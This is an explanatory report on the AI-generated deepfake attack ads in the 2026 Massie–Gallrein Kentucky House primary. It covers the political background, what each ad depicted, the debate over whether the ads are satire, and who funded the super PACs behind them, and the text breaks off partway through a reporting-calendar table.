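# The AI-generated attack ads in the 2026 Massie–Gallrein primary in Kentucky

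## What was the Massie–Gallrein race about?

The Massie–Gallrein race was the May 19, 2026, Republican primary for the US House seat in Kentucky's 4th congressional district. Thomas Massie, who had held the seat since 2012, lost to Ed Gallrein, a retired Navy SEAL officer whom President Donald Trump had asked to run against him. Gallrein won the general election in November and takes office in January 2027. The primary was the most expensive in House history, at $37 million by Sonka's (2026) count in *A record-shattering $37M was spent on Kentucky’s Massie-Gallrein race*.

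During the campaign, a group on each side ran an attack ad containing deepfakes of the other side's candidate. A deepfake is a realistic video, image or audio recording, made or altered with AI, that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not. One ad showed Massie in a hotel with two Democratic congresswomen, and the other showed Gallrein running away from a battlefield. Both groups were accusing the candidate they opposed of disloyalty to Trump, and the ads are hard to understand without knowing about the quarrel between Trump and Massie that led to the race.

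### The district and the candidates

The 4th district lies along the Ohio River in northeastern Kentucky. Most of its votes come from Boone, Kenton and Campbell counties, across the river from Cincinnati, and from Oldham County in the Louisville suburbs, according to PBS NewsHour's *Trump-backed Gallrein defeats Rep. Thomas Massie in GOP primary* (2026). Republicans have held the seat almost without interruption since the 1960s, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump-Massie Showdown Comes to a Head in Kentucky Primary* (2026). Trump carried the district by 35 points in 2024, according to WCPO, a Cincinnati television station. The main electoral risk for a Republican incumbent in such a district is therefore the primary, not the general election.

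Kentucky's primaries are also closed, so only registered Republicans could vote in this one. Massie could not count on votes from Democrats or independents who approved of a Republican defying the president, and most Republicans in the district liked Trump.

They had long liked Massie too. He is an engineer with two degrees from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and he ran the government of rural Lewis County before he entered Congress. His politics are libertarian. He opposes warrantless surveillance, military intervention abroad and most growth in federal spending, and he has voted against his own party's bills often enough to earn the nickname "Mr. No". He still won his primaries easily, taking 76% of the vote in 2024. WEKU's *Trump-backed PAC airs ads blasting Massie over policy disagreements* (2025) found that he had not dropped below 67% in any primary since his first.

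Gallrein was much less familiar to voters. He is a farmer from Shelby County who served in the Navy for three decades and retired as a captain. In his only previous campaign, he lost a 2024 primary for the Kentucky Senate by 118 votes. Trump endorsed him on October 17, 2025, before he was a candidate. Forward Kentucky's *Trump endorses Shelby County Republican to challenge Thomas Massie in Kentucky* reported the post, in which Trump wrote that he hoped Gallrein would get into the race. Gallrein entered four days later. He then made few public appearances and declined to debate Massie, which left much of the arguing to paid advertising.

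### Why Trump wanted Massie out

Massie had fallen out with Trump before and kept his seat. In March 2020 he tried to hold up a $2 trillion pandemic relief bill by forcing House members to return to Washington and vote on it in person. Trump called for the party to throw him out, but endorsed him two years later. Massie then backed Florida governor Ron DeSantis against Trump for the 2024 presidential nomination, yet he and Trump endorsed each other that year, according to Michigan Public's *Endorsed by Trump, Ed Gallrein defeats Rep. Thomas Massie* (2026).

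On May 22, 2025, Massie was one of two House Republicans to vote against the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the package of tax cuts, border funding and spending cuts that was the main legislative project of Trump's second term. He also voted against the final version in July. FactCheck.org pointed out in *MAGA Ad Distorts How Massie Diverges from Trump* that he had voted for Trump's 2017 tax cuts, wanted to extend them, and had long supported a border wall. He opposed the 2025 bill because of the deficit. It cut taxes immediately but left most of the spending cuts to later years, and he believed those cuts would never come.

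Massie and Trump also clashed over Iran in June 2025. Massie introduced a resolution to keep the United States out of the war between Israel and Iran, arguing that the Constitution leaves such decisions to Congress. When Trump bombed Iranian nuclear sites a few days later, Massie objected publicly, and Trump promised the same day to campaign in Kentucky for whoever ran against Massie. Massie made the same argument in 2026 about US military action in Venezuela and the new war with Iran. Gallrein sided with Trump, and at a rally in March 2026 he called Massie's opposition to action in Iran "unforgivable", LEO Weekly reported.

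The third dispute concerned the government's files on Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and convicted sex offender who died in jail in 2019 while awaiting trial on sex-trafficking charges. Massie and the California Democrat Ro Khanna led the House effort to force the files' release, and the Epstein Files Transparency Act became law in November 2025. This dispute drew the most attention outside Kentucky. The Associated Press presented it as Trump's motive in the headline of its report on the result, *Trump gets revenge on Epstein rebel Thomas Massie in Kentucky GOP primary* (Bedayn and Lovan, 2026).

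The order of events suggests that the Epstein act at most aggravated an existing conflict. Trump's advisers were already looking for a challenger in June 2025, about five months before the act passed, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025). Two of them, Chris LaCivita and Tony Fabrizio, had by then set up MAGA KY (also called MAGA Kentucky), a committee whose sole purpose was to defeat Massie. They created it two days after he introduced his Iran resolution and three days before the bombing. The effort to remove Massie, prompted by the budget vote and the dispute over Iran, had an organization and a $1 million advertising budget four months before it had a candidate.

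### Why pro-Israel groups joined in

Pro-Israel organizations had their own reasons to oppose Massie, some of which long predated his conflict with Trump. He votes against US aid to Israel. In 2019 he was the only Republican to oppose a House resolution condemning the movement to boycott the country, and he later introduced a bill that would have required AIPAC, the largest pro-Israel lobby in Washington, to register as a foreign agent. Opponents accused him of antisemitism, which he denied, saying he opposes foreign aid to any country.

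The Republican Jewish Coalition and United Democracy Project, AIPAC's election-spending arm, both paid for advertising in the race. Jewish Insider said Massie's defeat removed one of the groups' leading Republican antagonists. Massie called the primary a referendum on whether Israel could buy seats in Congress, and on election night he joked that his concession call had taken a while because he had to find Gallrein in Tel Aviv.

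Massie faced two campaigns against him, with overlapping aims and somewhat different grievances. Both Trump and Gallrein most often accused him of betraying Trump, an attack that Republican primary voters could follow without having a view on foreign aid.

### How loyalty became the argument

Gallrein built his candidacy on that charge. When he entered the race, he said Kentuckians deserved a congressman who would "stand with our president, not against him", Newsday reported. Trump went further at a rally in Hebron, in Boone County, in March 2026. He called Massie disloyal to the Republican Party, the people of Kentucky and the United States, according to Horsley's *President Trump rallies at Hebron in support of Massie challenger*.

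"If I were running against Donald Trump, I'd be in trouble," Massie told the Lexington Herald-Leader in June 2025, but he was reassured that his actual opponent would be somebody nobody had heard of. Trump's involvement made that much less reassuring. Massie could not win by attacking a president his own voters admired, so he tried to persuade them that they could support both men. Washington Examiner's *Massie aligns his voting record with Trump in new ad* (2026) reported that he released an ad in late April tying his record to Trump's policies. He argued that he voted with his party the vast majority of the time and broke with it only over proposals that violated Trump's own "America First" promises. He also brought in Republicans such as Lauren Boebert of Colorado to vouch for him, and Trump responded by calling for someone to run against Boebert too.

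Massie also turned the accusation back on Gallrein, who had left the Republican Party in May 2016, as Trump was securing his first presidential nomination, and had not rejoined until 2021. Massie's ally Marjorie Taylor Greene, a former Georgia congresswoman, called Gallrein "a true Never Trumper", the name for Republicans who refused to support Trump from the start. (Washington Examiner's *Massie feuds with Trump-endorsed opponent over Gallrein’s decision to ditch party label* covered the exchange.) In a video released the day before the vote, Trump said Gallrein had left the party because he could not stand Massie. Massie and his supporters also called Gallrein, a former SEAL, "woke Eddie". Axios' *Inside the wild fight to oust a top GOP Trump critic* reported that by May each candidate was accusing the other of being soft on diversity programs, transgender rights, Black Lives Matter and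 immigration.

The AI ads grew out of these lines of attack. MAGA KY's first television ad, in the summer of 2025, was conventional and placed a picture of Massie next to Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and two prominent figures of the American left, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. LaCivita said at the time, as quoted in The Hill's *Pro-Trump PAC targets Massie in first ad*, that voters would learn how Massie preferred the politics of "AOC and the radical left" to those of Trump. Ocasio-Cortez appeared again in the 2026 AI ad, as one of the women at the hotel. The message had hardly changed in ten months, but the AI ad showed a meeting that never took place, where the first ad had only put pictures of separate people side by side. Massie's supporters did something similar to Gallrein when they turned the complaint that he had walked out on his party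 into a scene of desertion under fire.

### Why a candidate cannot pull a super PAC's ad

Two super PACs made these ads, not the candidates' campaigns. MAGA KY made the one against Massie, and Kentucky 4th PAC, which supported Massie, made the one against Gallrein. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate its ads with them.

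Such groups spend money through independent expenditures. An independent expenditure pays for a message that urges the election or defeat of a particular candidate, and the spender must not coordinate it with any campaign. Campaign Legal Center's *Complaint* (2026), which the watchdog group filed against Kentucky 4th PAC over a missing financial report, defines the term in nearly the same way. The spending can lawfully be unlimited because it is independent. If a group plans an ad with a candidate, federal law treats the cost as a contribution to that candidate, and super PACs may not make such contributions.

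Each time a super PAC reports an independent expenditure, its treasurer has to certify that no candidate cooperated in the spending, requested it or suggested it. Gary Backus, the treasurer of Kentucky 4th PAC, certified this under penalty of perjury in the group's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), which covers $789,600 of television advertising and mail against Gallrein.

A candidate therefore has no authority over a super PAC's ad that helps him. The group produces the ad, buys the airtime and decides when to stop running it. The candidate can publicly condemn the ad and ask the group to remove it, but the group can ignore him. People on both sides in Kentucky nonetheless held the opposing candidate responsible. Gallrein's spokesperson circulated a statement in which a retired colonel called on Massie to apologize for the battlefield ad and take it down. Massie could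 have apologized, but he had no power to take the ad down, as WKMS explained in *AI ‘deepfake’ ads attack Massie and Gallrein in northern Kentucky GOP primary* (2026).

MAGA KY was independent only in the legal sense that it was separate from Gallrein's campaign. It was still tied to Trump, who was not a candidate in the primary and whose senior advisers ran the group.

### The order of events

Accounts of the race can easily give the impression that both AI ads first appeared in May 2026, because most people outside the district heard of them together, after the ad about Massie came out. The AI incident database of the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, has one entry for both ads, *AI-Generated Deepfake Ads Target Kentucky GOP Candidates in Defamatory Political Attacks* (2026), dated May 4.

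The ad against Gallrein was about a month older than the ad against Massie. On May 5, WKMS dated it to "a month ago", and the financial records are consistent with that. Kentucky 4th PAC registered in mid-March, reported no spending through the end of that month, and began spending against Gallrein on April 1. The ad against Massie was new when reporters asked him about it on May 4, after a televised debate that Gallrein had skipped. Massie's supporters were therefore the first in this race to air a deepfake of an opponent, although the ad against Massie became better known.

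- June 27, 2025: MAGA KY starts running its first conventional television ad against Massie.
- October 17, 2025: Trump endorses Gallrein, who enters the race on October 21.
- March 2026: Trump holds his rally for Gallrein in Hebron. Kentucky 4th PAC registers on March 16.
- About the start of April 2026: Kentucky 4th PAC releases the AI ad against Gallrein.
- About May 4, 2026: MAGA KY releases the AI ad against Massie, two days before the first in-person absentee voting.
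- May 19, 2026: Gallrein wins the primary.

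## What did the AI-generated ads show, and how did each side defend or condemn them?

Each of the two AI ads used an invented event to represent a complaint about a candidate's politics. MAGA KY, the pro-Trump super PAC, invented an affair to argue that Massie sides with Democrats. Kentucky 4th PAC, which supported Massie, invented an act of desertion to argue that Gallrein had abandoned Trump. Nobody claimed that either scene was real. People argued more about whether the scenes would fool viewers and how badly the other side had behaved than about whether the complaints were fair.

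### The hotel ad against Massie

The ad opens with the words "Thomas Massie caught in a throuple!", meaning a romantic relationship among three people. The other two are Representatives Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York and Ilhan Omar of Minnesota, both members of "the Squad", an informal group of progressive House Democrats. AI-generated images show Massie holding hands and having dinner with the women. The three then check into a hotel, and the ad implies that they go into a room together. Massie is married, so anyone who took the story literally would think he was committing adultery.

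Some of the images imitate security-camera footage and others tabloid photographs, according to WKMS. In *Massie blasts AI ad as 'disgusting and defamatory'*, James (2026) described the editing as exposé-style. The makers chose formats that people associate with proof of wrongdoing.

The narrator's script is less literal than the pictures. Salon's *AI is breaking our political reality* (2026) quotes the narrator as saying, after announcing the throuple, that Massie is "cheating with the Squad on the America First movement". The narrator calls this "worse than adultery" and a "complete and total betrayal of President Trump and Kentucky conservatives".

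Small white letters at the bottom of the screen read, "This satirical ad was created with artificial intelligence." This is an AI label, a notice that an ad's makers used AI. Other outlets transcribed it with "using" in place of "with", but in both versions the sponsor discloses that AI produced the ad and describes it as satire.

### Does Massie side with Democrats?

MAGA KY had been making this accusation in ordinary ads since the summer of 2025. In the first, "Radical Democrats", the narrator asked when Massie had decided to start voting with them, then listed his votes against Trump's tax cuts, against finishing the border wall, and against a ban on taxpayer-funded "sex changes for minors". The narrator of another ad, quoted by the Washington news outlet NOTUS, credited Trump with ending taxes on tips, overtime and Social Security and said Massie "joined the Democrats and voted no".

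*MAGA Ad Distorts How Massie Diverges from Trump*, a FactCheck.org article, compared the first ad with Massie's record. All three charges came from his opposition to the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, but his position on each issue was close to Trump's. He supported the tax cuts, voted for more than $5 billion in wall funding for fiscal year 2019, and co-sponsored a 2023 bill to provide another $15 billion. He opposes gender-affirming surgery for children, and the Senate removed the Act's ban on funding it while the ad was running. Massie pointed out that, by the ad's logic, everyone who still supported the Act now favored such surgery.

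Massie also complained in a June 2025 interview that the bill's tax breaks for tips and overtime would expire after three years, and he called its accounting a "budget gimmick". He objected that the bill did too little to reduce spending, which was nearly the opposite of most Democrats' objection.

The accusation still has some basis. In 2019 Massie voted with Democrats to overturn the national emergency that Trump had declared to pay for the border wall, because he thought Congress should decide how to spend the money. He has also broken with Trump's allies over surveillance and defense funding, and he worked closely with Ro Khanna, a Democrat, to force the release of the Epstein files. But MAGA KY's ad showed Omar and Ocasio-Cortez in the hotel rather than Khanna.

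Massie sometimes votes with Democrats, but suggesting that he shares the Squad's politics is misleading. The charge that he had broken with Trump is much better founded, because the two men disagreed over the budget bill, Iran and the 2024 nomination. Whether that betrayed "Kentucky conservatives" is a matter of opinion, and Massie would say that he cast most of those votes on conservative grounds. Michigan Public reported his view that he agrees with Trump more than he conflicts with him.

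The 2025 ad was misleading, but it named particular policies, so FactCheck.org could check how Massie had voted on them. The narration that news outlets quoted from the AI ad doesn't mention any votes. Massie could easily deny the affair, since it was fictional, but the ad gave him nothing specific to answer about his record.

### The battlefield ad against Gallrein

Kentucky 4th PAC's ad has two invented scenes. In one, a frightened Gallrein runs from a Trump rally. In the other, he runs from a battlefield while Trump stays and shoots at unseen enemies. The narrator places Trump "in the foxhole" and says Gallrein, whom he calls "Woke Eddie", "tucked his tail and ran".

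WKMS found no apparent notice in the ad that it used AI. The station treated both this ad and the one against Massie as broadcast ads, and Kentucky 4th PAC reported a $750,000 purchase of television advertising against Gallrein dated April 13. The filing does not list which ads the money paid for, so how often this one ran cannot be determined from it.

The rally scene reverses what happened only weeks earlier, when Gallrein spoke in support of Trump during Trump's March visit to Hebron. He led a "U-S-A" chant as he left the stage, according to News From The States' *In Kentucky, Trump embraces Rep. Thomas Massie’s Republican challenger*. Massie's campaign mocked the speech, saying that Gallrein's voice had cracked and that he had struggled to read the teleprompter, but even its account had him speaking in support of Trump.

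The battlefield scene has no basis in Gallrein's record either. He spent three decades in the Navy, and Horsley reported that Trump praised his service at the same rally. Trump never served in the military, so the scene reverses the two men's histories. It also attacks the part of Gallrein's biography that voters were most likely to know and respect.

### Did Gallrein abandon Trump?

The desertion stands for Gallrein's departure from the Republican Party. Massie's own campaign had already made the accusation in a conventional ad. *Massie ad labels challenger 'Trump traitor'* (Rego, 2026) describes the March 19 ad, which opened with pictures of Massie and Trump together and then accused Gallrein of disloyalty to the president. Kentucky 4th PAC's ad repeated the message about two weeks later.

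Gallrein was indeed outside the party for nearly all of Trump's first term, and voters could reasonably ask him why. Trump said Gallrein left because he could not stand Massie, but that does not explain the timing very well, because Massie had been in Congress for more than three years when Gallrein left in 2016. Still, the change of registration does not establish what Gallrein thought of Trump, and it is even weaker evidence of how he would vote in Congress a decade later. By 2026 he was promising to support the president's agenda unequivocally, and Trump had picked him to do so.

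The accusation had some support as a comment on 2016, but it was plainly wrong about which candidate would be more loyal to Trump in the next Congress. Nothing supported the suggestion of cowardice, which came entirely from the battlefield setting.

### Other AI-generated ads in the race

At least one more pro-Massie ad used AI. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* mentions an AI-generated elephant, the Republican Party's symbol, with Trump-like hair and a MAGA cap, but doesn't give the ad's sponsor or date. The elephant is a cartoon and doesn't show a real person doing something he did not do, so it is not a deepfake in the usual sense. Axios described AI use in the primary as widespread on both sides, so there may have been other examples that reporters did not describe.

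Some of the harshest material had no reported connection to AI. In May, Hold The Line PAC ran a minute-long ad saying the "LGBTQ mafia" had bought Gallrein. It showed a rainbow-colored Star of David behind Paul Singer, a Jewish billionaire who donated to the effort against Massie and has given to gay-rights causes. Axios covered this ad in the same article as the two deepfakes but did not describe it as AI-generated.

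### What Massie and his allies said

Massie responded to the hotel ad on May 4, after the debate on KET, Kentucky's public television network. On X he called it "disgusting and defamatory" and said it reeked of desperation. He wrote that its makers were hoping "the older generation" would not recognize it as a lie made with AI. He told reporters that the ad was "beyond the pale" and that losing campaigns always resort to this kind of thing. He thought it was so ridiculous that it might backfire. He also said older voters who had never heard of AI would think they were watching him on a real date.

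Those two predictions conflict, although each could be right about different viewers. After he lost, Massie stood by only the second, telling NBC's *Meet the Press* that the AI videos had been "very effective on the boomers", according to TheWrap's *Thomas Massie Says He Lost Republican Primary Over $25 Million MAGA Campaign*.

In his post about the MAGA KY ad, Massie blamed "Woke Eddie's billionaire puppet masters". Mohapatra (2026) quotes this line in an article about Kentucky 4th PAC, which supported Massie, and the office-supply store where it keeps its mailbox. Readers of that article could mistakenly think Kentucky 4th PAC made the ad.

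Marjorie Taylor Greene defended Massie the same day, writing that he had "NEVER dined, held hands with, or intimately engaged with" the two women. She also argued that the ad violated a federal law on intimate images and urged Massie to sue the people who had funded, made or distributed it. The Daily Beast's *MAGA Wildcard Deploys First Lady’s Law to Blow Up GOP Attack Ad* reported her posts and noted that a PAC supporting Massie had already released an AI-generated video attacking Gallrein. The coverage of Massie's and Greene's complaints includes no criticism of that video from either of them.

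### What Gallrein's side said

Gallrein's spokesperson responded to the battlefield ad by giving WKMS a statement from a supporter, Col. Walter Herd of Simpsonville, who called the ad an "insult to all veterans". Herd said Gallrein had moved "to the sound of the guns for three decades", and that Massie, who never served, was calling a decorated combat veteran a coward and a traitor. He added that making up such a lie was itself an act of cowardice.

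Herd also said that Massie and "his Democrat backers" had created the battlefield ad. Kentucky 4th PAC created it, and the group had not yet disclosed any donors when Herd made the statement, so he had no public record to support his claim about the backers. Massie and Greene made a similar accusation when they attributed the hotel ad to Gallrein's backers.

MAGA KY does not appear to have defended its ad in public. The Daily Beast asked the group for comment and published no reply. Gallrein's adviser Tim Murtaugh told Axios in a statement that it was a shame to see Massie end his career "this way", but he did not address the hotel ad. Neither Omar nor Ocasio-Cortez is known to have commented, although the ad showed both of them in a sexual scandal during a primary they had no part in.

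### The argument that the hotel ad is satire

Since MAGA KY said nothing, the sponsor's only defense is the word "satirical" in the label. *Ad accuses Massie of being in a 'throuple' with Squad members*, published by the conservative opinion site The Daily BS, sets out what the ad's defenders might say, along with the complaints against it. The defense depends on a claim about the ad's wording, a comparison with political cartoons, and the label. If all three hold up, a reasonable viewer would take the ad as a rude joke about Massie's politics and would not believe he had an affair.

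The strongest part of the defense is the ad's wording. The narrator says that Massie is cheating on "the America First movement", and nobody can cheat romantically on a movement. The phrase "worse than adultery" also supports the defense, although The Daily BS does not mention it, because it would be an odd thing to say about someone actually being accused of adultery. Anyone who listens to the whole script should be able to tell that the affair is a metaphor for a political alliance.

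But the metaphor comes late. The first words on the screen say only that Massie was caught in a throuple. Journalists punctuated the narrator's opening differently. James and Gerbo (2026), in a video report for The Washington Times, include "in Washington" in the sentence about the throuple, while The Daily Beast and The Daily BS attach it to the line about cheating on the movement. In both versions, viewers hear about the throuple before anything indicates that it isn't literal. The pictures show a dinner and a hotel but nothing about a vote or a bill, so somebody watching with the sound off would see only the affair.

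The comparison with cartoons has a similar weakness. Cartoonists have long exaggerated politicians' alliances, and a drawing of Massie in bed with the Squad would have been crude but familiar. Anyone could have seen that it was made up, even without knowing anything about the people in it. Viewers of a realistic video have to work that out from the story, and a politician having an affair at a hotel is believable.

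A defender could reply that the ad parodies tabloid journalism and that a parody has to look like what it mocks, so fake security footage could be part of the joke. This is a better argument than the one about cartoons, but the joke works only for people who recognize the imitation, and the ad reached a general audience of primary voters. The Washington Times (2026) put the objection to researchers who study aging and deception. Natalie Ebner of the University of Florida told the paper that deepfakes "basically look more real than real material". She was describing deepfakes generally, and neither she nor her colleague reported testing this ad on anyone.

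Defenders also rely on the label, which describes the ad as satirical and AI-generated. The label is accurate about the AI, and MAGA KY deserves credit for including it. But it is small and sits at the bottom of the screen, under pictures designed to hold the viewer's attention. The word "satirical" is also only the sponsor's description, and whether the ad is satire depends on how viewers can be expected to understand it.

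On balance, the script is satirical, but the realistic images weaken the satire. MAGA KY could have kept the pun, the accusation and the two congresswomen while using drawings or an obviously absurd setting. The realistic footage added nothing to the political point and could have led some viewers to believe the affair had happened. That does not prove that the group intended to deceive anyone, since it may have chosen realistic video because it is more striking.

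The ads may do harm even when viewers know they are fake, although both sides of this dispute assume that the harm depends on viewers being fooled. Salon cites the philosophers Mark Alfano and Michał Klincewicz, who argue that AI-generated propaganda works because its presentation bypasses reasoning and appeals directly to the emotions. If they are right, Republicans who knew the hotel scene was fake might still associate Massie more strongly with two politicians they disliked. The ad's defenders could accept this and answer that political cartoons do the same. Guilherme Ramos, who has studied how people share misinformation, likewise told The Washington Times that people have always shared false stories and misleading pictures for partisan reasons, and that AI makes such stories more vivid and "sticky".

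The satire defense also justifies the portrayal of Omar and Ocasio-Cortez less well than the portrayal of Massie. The depicted affair is supposed to comment on his political conduct, but it makes no comparable point about theirs. They appear in it because Republican voters know and dislike them.

### Is the battlefield ad satire too?

Kentucky 4th PAC did not label its ad as satire, as far as reporters noticed. The same reasoning still applies to the ad in some respects but not others.

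The quoted narration is more ambiguous than that of MAGA KY's hotel ad, in which the narrator says what Massie is supposed to be cheating on. "Tucked his tail and ran" is a metaphor for Gallrein leaving the Republican Party in 2016, but the line includes neither the party nor the year. A viewer who had never heard about Gallrein's registration might think that the ad was calling him disloyal or that he had run away from a fight.

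The battlefield pictures are easier to recognize as fiction than the hotel pictures. Almost every American adult knows that Trump has not fought in a war, so they can tell that a scene of him firing from a foxhole is fake. Herd called it a "Disneyland AI cartoon", which he meant as an insult, but which also suggests that he did not expect people to mistake the footage for real.

The rally scene has no such giveaway. Trump often holds rallies, he had just held one for Gallrein, and a nervous man leaving a crowd is a plausible sight. Viewers who had not followed the Hebron event had no obvious way to know that Gallrein had spoken there, and no label on the screen told them the footage was AI-generated. The hotel ad was more honest on this point because it did carry a label, though in small print.

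People who excuse the hotel ad because its story is ridiculous should also excuse the foxhole scene, and people who condemn it for faking realistic footage should also object to the rally scene. Neither camp applied its standard to the ad that helped its own candidate. Massie mainly objected that the hotel ad would deceive people. Herd called the battlefield ad a lie, but most of his statement was about the disrespect of portraying a combat veteran as a coward. Labeling the footage as AI-generated would not have addressed that complaint.

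## Who paid for the ads, and what could voters know about it?

A handful of wealthy donors paid for most of MAGA KY's advertising, and voters could learn the best-known donors' names before the primary. Almost all of Kentucky 4th PAC's money came from one nonprofit, Tamarack Aspen, Inc. The PAC did not disclose this until two weeks after the vote, and the people who funded the nonprofit are still unknown.

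Super PACs report their donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces federal campaign finance law. Viewers could learn from MAGA KY's label that the hotel footage was artificial, but they had to look in the FEC's records to find out who had funded the group.

### How much of the $37 million the two groups spent

Sonka, a reporter for Kentucky Public Radio, reviewed the campaigns' and super PACs' filings in July 2026. The two sides spent almost the same amount, a little over $18 million each. The previous spending record for a House primary was $25 million, set in the 2024 New York Democratic primary in which George Latimer beat Representative Jamaal Bowman.

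| Spender | Side | Spent | Largest reported source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massie's campaign | Massie | nearly $9 million | Individual donors |
| MAGA KY | Gallrein | $7.4 million | America 21 PAC |
| Kentucky 4th PAC | Massie | $6.7 million | Tamarack Aspen, Inc. |
| United Democracy Project | Gallrein | $4.1 million | AIPAC |
| RJC Victory Fund | Gallrein | $3.9 million | Kua Ventures LLC |
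| Gallrein's campaign | Gallrein | $3 million | Individual donors |
| Kentucky First PAC | Massie | $1.4 million | Protect Freedom PAC |
| Make Liberty Win | Massie | $1.1 million | Young Americans for Liberty |
| Hold The Line PAC | Massie | $330,000 | Heritage Dairy LLC |
| Gun Rights America | Massie | $34,000 | National Association for Gun Rights |

MAGA KY accounted for about a fifth of the total and Kentucky 4th PAC for slightly less. Each was the largest outside spender on its side. Kentucky 4th PAC supplied about 70% of the super PAC money spent for Massie, while MAGA KY supplied just under half of that spent for Gallrein. These sums include the groups' conventional ads, and neither group has reported what its AI ad cost.

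NOTUS's *Out-of-State Money Helped Take Down Thomas Massie* found that fewer than 6% of the named individual contributions to either campaign came from ZIP codes in the district.

Both sides also benefited from dark money, election spending whose original source the public cannot see, often because it passes through a nonprofit. The RJC Victory Fund, the super PAC of the Republican Jewish Coalition, spent most of its money on positive ads about Gallrein. It reported receiving $5 million from Kua Ventures, a company with a New Hampshire mailing address and no online presence. Tamarack Aspen matters more here only because its money paid for a deepfake.

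### Why published figures differ

News reports from the same few weeks give quite different totals, partly because they count different things. After the vote, NOTUS reported a total of $32.6 million from AdImpact, a firm that tracks political advertising, which covers only ads. Sonka counted all the spending that the campaigns and super PACs reported, including campaign staff and other running costs.

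On May 11, eight days before the primary, Axios used AdImpact's data to put MAGA KY's spending at $5.6 million and Kentucky 4th PAC's at $4.6 million. Those totals were not final, because both groups were still buying airtime. Kentucky 4th PAC reported another $1.6 million of spending over the next three days.

The most confusing numbers were on the FEC's own website. LINK nky (2026), a northern Kentucky news outlet, checked it shortly before the primary and found only $2.3 million in spending by MAGA KY against Massie, but noted that other outlets had much higher figures. The page for Gallrein showed no spending against him, although Kentucky 4th PAC had by then reported $6,698,000.

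The likely explanation is that super PACs report large purchases twice, first in a notice filed within a day or two and later in a regular report of all their income and expenses. The totals LINK nky saw are consistent with a page that adds up only the regular reports, and Kentucky 4th PAC's only regular report at that point was blank. A voter who looked up Gallrein on the official site could easily have concluded that nobody was spending to defeat him.

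### Who funded MAGA KY?

LaCivita, who had co-managed Trump's 2024 campaign, and Fabrizio, Trump's pollster, founded MAGA KY. Schouten reported for CNN in June 2025 that the group shared a treasurer with MAGA Inc., Trump's main super PAC. LaCivita promised to spend "whatever it takes", according to Axios' *Trump launches MAGA PAC in effort to oust Rep. Massie from Congress* (2025).

The group's first donors were public about nine months before the primary. MAGA KY's *Summary Page of Receipts and Disbursements* (2025), which covers the last twelve days of June 2025, lists exactly $2 million raised and $490,364 spent. Washington Examiner's *Pro-Israel billionaires spent over $1.5 million in 38 days* (2025) accounted for all of the income that August:

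- The New York hedge fund manager Paul Singer gave $1 million.
- Preserve America PAC, which gets most of its money from the casino owner Miriam Adelson, gave $750,000.
- John Paulson, a hedge fund manager in Florida, gave $250,000.

Sonka described the $750,000 as a direct gift from Adelson, but it came through Preserve America. The difference is small because Adelson is that PAC's main donor, but it shows how super PACs can pass money to one another. This also happened on a larger scale in 2026. MAGA KY launched nearly $3 million of its ads in the last two weeks of the campaign, mostly with money from another super PAC, America 21, which gave it $4.4 million in total. MAGA Inc. added $560,000 in the final week.

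America 21 had to report its own donors, so anyone could trace the money one step further. Singer was again the largest donor, giving the two groups $3 million in total. Jonathan Pollock, co-chief executive of Singer's investment firm, gave America 21 $1 million, as did The Conservative Record, a news site linked to the commentators Mark Levin and Glenn Beck. Stephen Schwarzman, who runs the private equity firm Blackstone, gave $400,000. Kelly Craft, a Kentucky donor and former candidate for governor, gave $100,000.

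The hotel ad came out just as this last burst of advertising was starting, so America 21's donors probably covered much of the ad's cost. But the filings do not show which gifts paid for which ads.

Voters did not have all of this in May. Regular reports due before the primary covered money received up to April 29, and Sonka drew his fuller account of the late money from filings released in July. But the biggest names were in the news. Two days before the vote, Massie named Singer and Adelson on ABC and said that "three billionaires from outside of Kentucky" were trying to buy the seat.

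Massie was right that billionaires provided MAGA KY's initial money, since those three donors were behind all of its first $2 million, but he didn't mention the money on his own side. The investor Jeff Yass is the main funder of Protect Freedom PAC, which supplied nearly all of Kentucky First's money. At the time, nobody outside Kentucky 4th PAC could say who was paying for the largest advertising campaign against Gallrein.

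### Who funded Kentucky 4th PAC?

Robert Berner, a lawyer in Dayton, Ohio, incorporated Tamarack Aspen in Delaware on March 13, 2026. Kentucky 4th PAC registered with the FEC three days later. Tamarack Aspen is a 501(c)(4), a type of tax-exempt nonprofit that may spend money on politics and generally does not have to disclose its donors publicly. Its mailing address is a FedEx shipping center in Dallas. Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, searched for signs of activity by Tamarack Aspen and found no website, social media account or business listing, according to its *Supplemental Complaint* (2026).

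The PAC used a mailbox at a Staples store in Florence, Kentucky. Its treasurer, Gary Backus, had run a similar operation, the Progressive Century Project, which registered in October 2024 and spent almost $590,000 on Senate races in Wisconsin and Arizona within two weeks. The project reported its donors a month after the election and eventually named only one, a Delaware company that was a few months old.

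Kentucky 4th PAC's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), filed on June 10, gives its final accounts. The PAC raised $6,728,250, of which Tamarack Aspen gave $6,700,750 in ten installments. Five individuals gave the other $27,500 in May. The battlefield ad had already come out by then, so whatever the PAC had paid for it came entirely from Tamarack Aspen. This makes the battlefield ad's funding easier to trace than the hotel ad's, but only as far as the nonprofit.

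The amounts also suggest that the PAC had no budget of its own. Tamarack Aspen gave it $750,250 on April 10, three days before it bought $750,000 of television time. In early May, two gifts totaling $1.6 million matched the price of another airtime purchase, and a $40,000 gift on May 12 matched the price of a mailing. Somebody was apparently sending the PAC the price of each batch of ads. The extra $250 in April would have covered bank fees. On June 10 the PAC sent its last $29,377.50 back to Tamarack Aspen.

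That pattern is good evidence that Tamarack Aspen and the PAC worked closely together, but it does not show whose money it was. Sonka described the source as a mystery in July, and no known public record or news report has identified it since.

### How the reporting calendar kept the donor hidden

Kentucky 4th PAC chose to file quarterly. A quarterly filer that spends money on a primary must also file a pre-primary report 12 days before the vote, covering the period up to 20 days before it. The PAC's calendar was as follows:

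| Date in 2026 | Event | What the public could see |
|---|---|---|
| March 16 | The PAC registers | Its name, treasurer and mailbox |
| March 31 | The first reporting period ends | Nothing new |
| April 1 | Tamarack Aspen gives $950,500 | Nothing |
| April 4 | The PAC starts filing spending notices | Purchases against Gallrein, but no donors |
| April 10 | Tamarack Aspen gives $750,250 | Nothing |
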